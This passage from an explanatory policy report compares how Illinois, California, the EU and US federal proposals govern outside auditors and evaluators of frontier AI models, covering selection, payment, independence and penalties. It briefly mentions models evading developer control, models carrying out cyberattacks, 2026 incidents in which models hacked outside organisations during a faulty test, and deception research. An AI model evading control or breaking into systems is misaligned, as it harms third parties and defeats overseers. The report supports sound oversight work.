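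Vigilant payments have a practical advantage over fines. The government could hold the money until it had checked the work, so it would never have to collect a large sum from a bankrupt evaluator. But a small evaluator has to pay its staff while it waits for the money, and some defects appear only years later. The researchers also worry that evaluators may refuse to take part if one missed danger could threaten their business. Paying most of the fee when the work is finished and holding back the rest for a year or two would help, although the amount held back would have to exceed what the evaluator could save by being careless.

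## Illinois, California and the European Union: what the law asks of evaluators

Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California regulates auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The European Union's code of practice commits the developers that sign it to outside testing before release, with two exceptions. In all three places, the developer still normally chooses its own evaluator, and the laws now in place include no common fund, compulsory insurance or payment for vigilance.

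### Illinois: a yearly audit of the company

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called by its bill number, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies it regulates, both backed it (Malackowski and Malackowski, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, 2026).

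The audit duty applies to a "large frontier developer". Such a company has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Calculations used for fine-tuning count towards the total. The Act is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have done this in one of three ways:

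- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act's section on risk management and assesses the company's internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, though the audits are usually described as safety audits of AI models, as in Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The risk management section requires the company to publish a safety framework and follow it, issue a report with each new model, regularly send the state summaries of the risks from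 models it uses internally, and avoid misleading statements about any of this.

A company can pass the audit with a weak framework, because it largely sets its own danger thresholds. The audit would be more useful against a company that has a good framework and ignores it.

Outside testing before release remains optional. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, and the report published with each new model must summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could lawfully report that none were. The company must also publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but its own framework explains how it decides which changes are substantial. A developer that considered an update minor, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, might not publish a new report.

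### Who may audit in Illinois, and who answers for a bad audit

The audit clause in the Illinois Act forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. The Act's definitions don't explain that term. A table in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* summarises the requirement with the words "financially independent" in quotation marks, but the clause doesn't contain that phrase.

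Shares in the developer would clearly count. A business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic might not, since Accenture can earn a great deal from Claude without owning any part of Anthropic. It is also unclear whether the rule covers the auditor's staff. The Act separately requires the audit report to list the conflicts of interest of everyone involved, so an employee who held shares in the developer might only have to disclose them.

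The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The Act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, and it doesn't forbid the auditor to sell consulting as well. It also doesn't limit how many years the relationship can last, though even Gujarat's ordinary audit system limited how long a firm could audit the same plant.

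Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety. Malackowski and Malackowski argue that the Act describes a profession that doesn't exist. An auditor can borrow methods from finance to check whether a company followed its written procedures, but judging whether those procedures are good enough is much harder. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still difficult to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most.

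The Act lets the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require auditors to read documents on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a copy and a summary. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The law does not explicitly give the auditor a right to dispute redactions in public, a right METR's embedded team has at Anthropic. Under the publication clause, the attorney general and the state's emergency agency also receive a redacted copy. But another clause exempts any unredacted copies they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected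 the state to obtain some.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the Act carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so people harmed by a model can't sue under it. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue. The penalty is probably still enough to make a developer hire an auditor, because a missing audit is easy to notice.

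The law does little to ensure that the audit is careful. The section that creates the audit sets duties for the auditor but no penalty for neglecting them, and the auditor does not need a state licence that could be revoked. The developer could sue for breach of contract but has little reason to sue an auditor for being too lenient.

### California: rules for auditors without a duty to hire one

California enacted two companion laws in September 2026. The first, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets evaluators apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, says the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and describes the scheme as voluntary. Under the law's text, nobody has to engage an IVO to develop, deploy or operate an AI system. The agency has until 1 January 2028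 to write the application rules and criteria.

An IVO may accept payment from the party it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. The market-rate limit could be useful because an unusually generous fee can reward leniency without any explicit condition. The agency must also consider whether the IVO's operations and management are independent of the party it assesses, and whether that party controls its conclusions. Each year, an IVO must report changes in its funding that bear on its independence.

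The agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must take account of six things:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

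These grounds are broad enough to cover careless work as well as dishonesty. A fault like the one in Irregular's test environment might fall under either of the last two. But developers could still hire an evaluator that had lost its designation. The loss would matter more if insurers or large customers began to require a designated IVO.

#### The legal protection that lawmakers removed

Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to take part. One version let developers use a model's certificate as a defence in injury lawsuits. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

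Under the original protection, a certificate would have been valuable to a developer even if the testing behind it was poor. Developers would have had good reason to look for the most lenient certifier, much as issuers pay for uninformative credit ratings when regulation rewards a high grade. The final wording lets a court consider how good the audit was, but it also gives developers less reason to commission one. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that may fall between these two versions. The state can approve up to five IVOs for a pilot, and companies that pass can obtain what *Key Institutional Considerations* calls "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

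#### Registration and conflicts of interest

The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), makes registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 for anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A test of what a model can do, such as Apollo's work on deception, probably doesn't qualify, but a review of whether a company's legally required safeguards work might.

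A registered auditor can't take a job if it has financial, commercial, employment or other ties likely to compromise its independence. A reasonable audit fee doesn't count as such a tie by itself. This is a better rule than Illinois's for a case like Accenture's, because it covers business relationships and is based on their likely effect on the auditor. Auditors also can't review their own work, which limits the common practice of selling advice and then auditing the result.

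The law is weaker on people who move between auditors and their clients. An auditor can't assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the client, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit also can't seek a job with the client until their work on it ends. An earlier version would have barred them from joining the client for another 12 months, but the final version lets them apply right away.

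The auditor gives its report to the client, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it. The report must describe anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in access. These disclosures would help the client's board, but outsiders would benefit only if someone released the report.

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor to the agency, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. It can also refer the case to the attorney general. The law sets no fine, but removal is a more serious threat than losing an IVO designation because it ends the auditor's right to sell covered audits in the state.

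Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules differently, by following their profession's standards. The agency refers any violation to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates it. An accounting firm could have more to lose under this arrangement because the board also licenses its other work.

### The European Union: a commitment with two exceptions

The EU's AI Act is binding and requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model that could cause large-scale harm, but its recitals accept either internal or independent external testing. The Code of Practice is one way to show compliance with the Act. Developers are free to use other methods, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Having two sets of rules has caused confusion, and some press accounts describe outside evaluation under the Code as a recommendation.

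For developers that sign the Code, outside evaluation is a commitment. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter has signatories ensure that qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to the developer's own staff. There are two exceptions:

1. The model is similarly safe as, or safer than, another model whose risk the developer has already found acceptable.
2. The developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

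The first exception depends on the developer judging that two models are alike, which may be hard to establish without tests. The second could matter because the field has only a few hundred full-time staff. Still, the second exception requires more effort than the promises in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks to use outsiders "as appropriate". A 20-day search would take five times as long as SecureBio's four-day test of GPT-6 Astra.

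The Code treats evaluators as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and the developer doesn't control their conclusions. California's SB 813 uses very similar language but omits financial dependence from that clause and deals with payment separately. The Code lets the developer choose the evaluator.

#### Access after release

Signatories also promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of a model after its release, including versions with minimal safeguards. They can provide access through an API, on their own premises, by supplying hardware or by publishing the model. The promise doesn't apply if equally safe models are already available to evaluators.

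Developers must publish how they select these evaluators, and can't train models on the evaluators' prompts and results without permission. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. To keep this protection, evaluators must handle sensitive data responsibly, avoid disrupting the model or endangering the public, and follow a disclosure policy. That policy must normally allow publication within 30 business days, although a serious risk can justify a longer delay.

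This arrangement deals with one of the main weaknesses of testing before a launch, since evaluators can take longer and try versions that ordinary customers don't get. But they would find a dangerous ability only after the public had the model, and a model with open weights could not then be recalled.

#### The Commission's own evaluators

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself instead of relying on evaluators the developer chose. It can do this if the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a large-scale risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model on its behalf, and can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

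Of the rules in force in Illinois, California and the EU, the Commission's power to appoint an evaluator is the closest to the Gujarat reform, because a public authority picks the evaluator and the developer can't refuse. The difference is that the Commission uses this power case by case, so a developer may go through several launches without facing such an evaluation.

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million. The grounds for a fine include refusing access for an evaluation. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on a provider's duties only if the modification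 uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

These fines apply to providers. An outside evaluator that does poor work for a developer faces no fine under the same rules, though it could lose its contract or damage its reputation.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Two federal proposals would make outside assessment more frequent than in Illinois. *Key Institutional Considerations* summarises both. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have IVOs audit frontier models for catastrophic risk twice a year. CAISI, the federal centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, would license the IVOs. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. Neither was law as of October 2026.

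A six-month cycle could still miss a model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had planned to release its successor in October. Assessing each major release and reviewing the company once a year would fit that pace better.

Federal action could also change what Illinois requires. The June draft would override some state AI laws. The Illinois Act also lets a developer comply by following a federal law the state has designated, if that law requires outside audits at least roughly equivalent to those in the Act.

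Anthropic has proposed a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold would be at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An evaluator's finding could decide whether the government intervened, so a developer would have much more reason to contest an unfavourable one.

### Should evaluators be immune from lawsuits?

The June draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, which broadly means doing wrong on purpose. It would therefore protect an evaluator that forgot to run an important test, but not one that knowingly reported a test it had never run.

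The first argument for immunity is that evaluators are small, so a lawsuit could cost them more than they earn from an assessment. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator earns $500,000 for an assessment and calls the model dangerous, and the developer sues for $10 million. If the claim has a 10% chance of success and costs $1 million to defend, the evaluator's expected loss is $2 million, four times its fee. Faced with that risk, it might tone down the report or refuse the work. Rating agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings after Dodd-Frank, which shows that refusing the work is a realistic response.

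Immunity could also make evaluators more accurate, by removing the one-sided liability that encourages false alarms.

The main objection to shielding evaluators from liability is that careless ones would pay nothing for the harm they cause. If the courts can't penalise them, they need to face another penalty, such as losing their licence. That would deter careless work only if the licensing authority checked enough evaluations to notice it.

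The hacking incidents of 2026 raise a further objection to immunity. Irregular blamed them on human error, which falls well short of wilful misconduct. If immunity covered damage done during a test, the organisations that models broke into could sue the developer but not the evaluator that ran the faulty environment. Those organisations never agreed to the test and could not protect themselves by contract.

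These arguments support protecting what an evaluator writes more strongly than protecting everything it does. A law could block suits over findings that an evaluator reached in good faith and with reasonable care, but leave it liable for damage its equipment causes. The law could also cap damages or require insurance, so that one accident wouldn't ruin a small evaluator. The EU Code's ban on retaliation is a narrower model, which restrains the developer from suing over good-faith work but doesn't limit the rights of other people who suffer harm.

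### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The accord is voluntary, so a company can hire a lenient auditor, or none, without breaking the law. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and in early October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

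### The rules side by side

| Rule | Compulsory? | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can be punished | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large frontier developers | Developer | Developer | Developer, up to $1 million and then $3 million; the audit section sets no penalty for auditors | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Whoever wants an assessment | The party assessed may pay | IVO, by suspension or loss of designation | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
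| California AB 1405 | Registration is; hiring an auditor isn't | Client | Client may pay | Auditor, by removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Registration from 1 January 2029 |
| EU Code, testing before release | For signatories, with two exceptions | Developer | Left to the parties | Developer, through fines under the AI Act | August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
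| EU AI Act, Commission's evaluations | Yes, when the Commission decides on one | Commission | Commission | Developer, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | 2 August 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Would be | CAISI would license the evaluators | Depends on the final text | IVOs open to lawsuits only for wilful misconduct | Not law |
| FRONTIER AI Act (bill) | Would be, for very large developers | Commerce Department would license the evaluators | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Not law |
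| White House Accord | No | Company, presumably | Company, presumably | Nobody | Signed 29 September 2026 |
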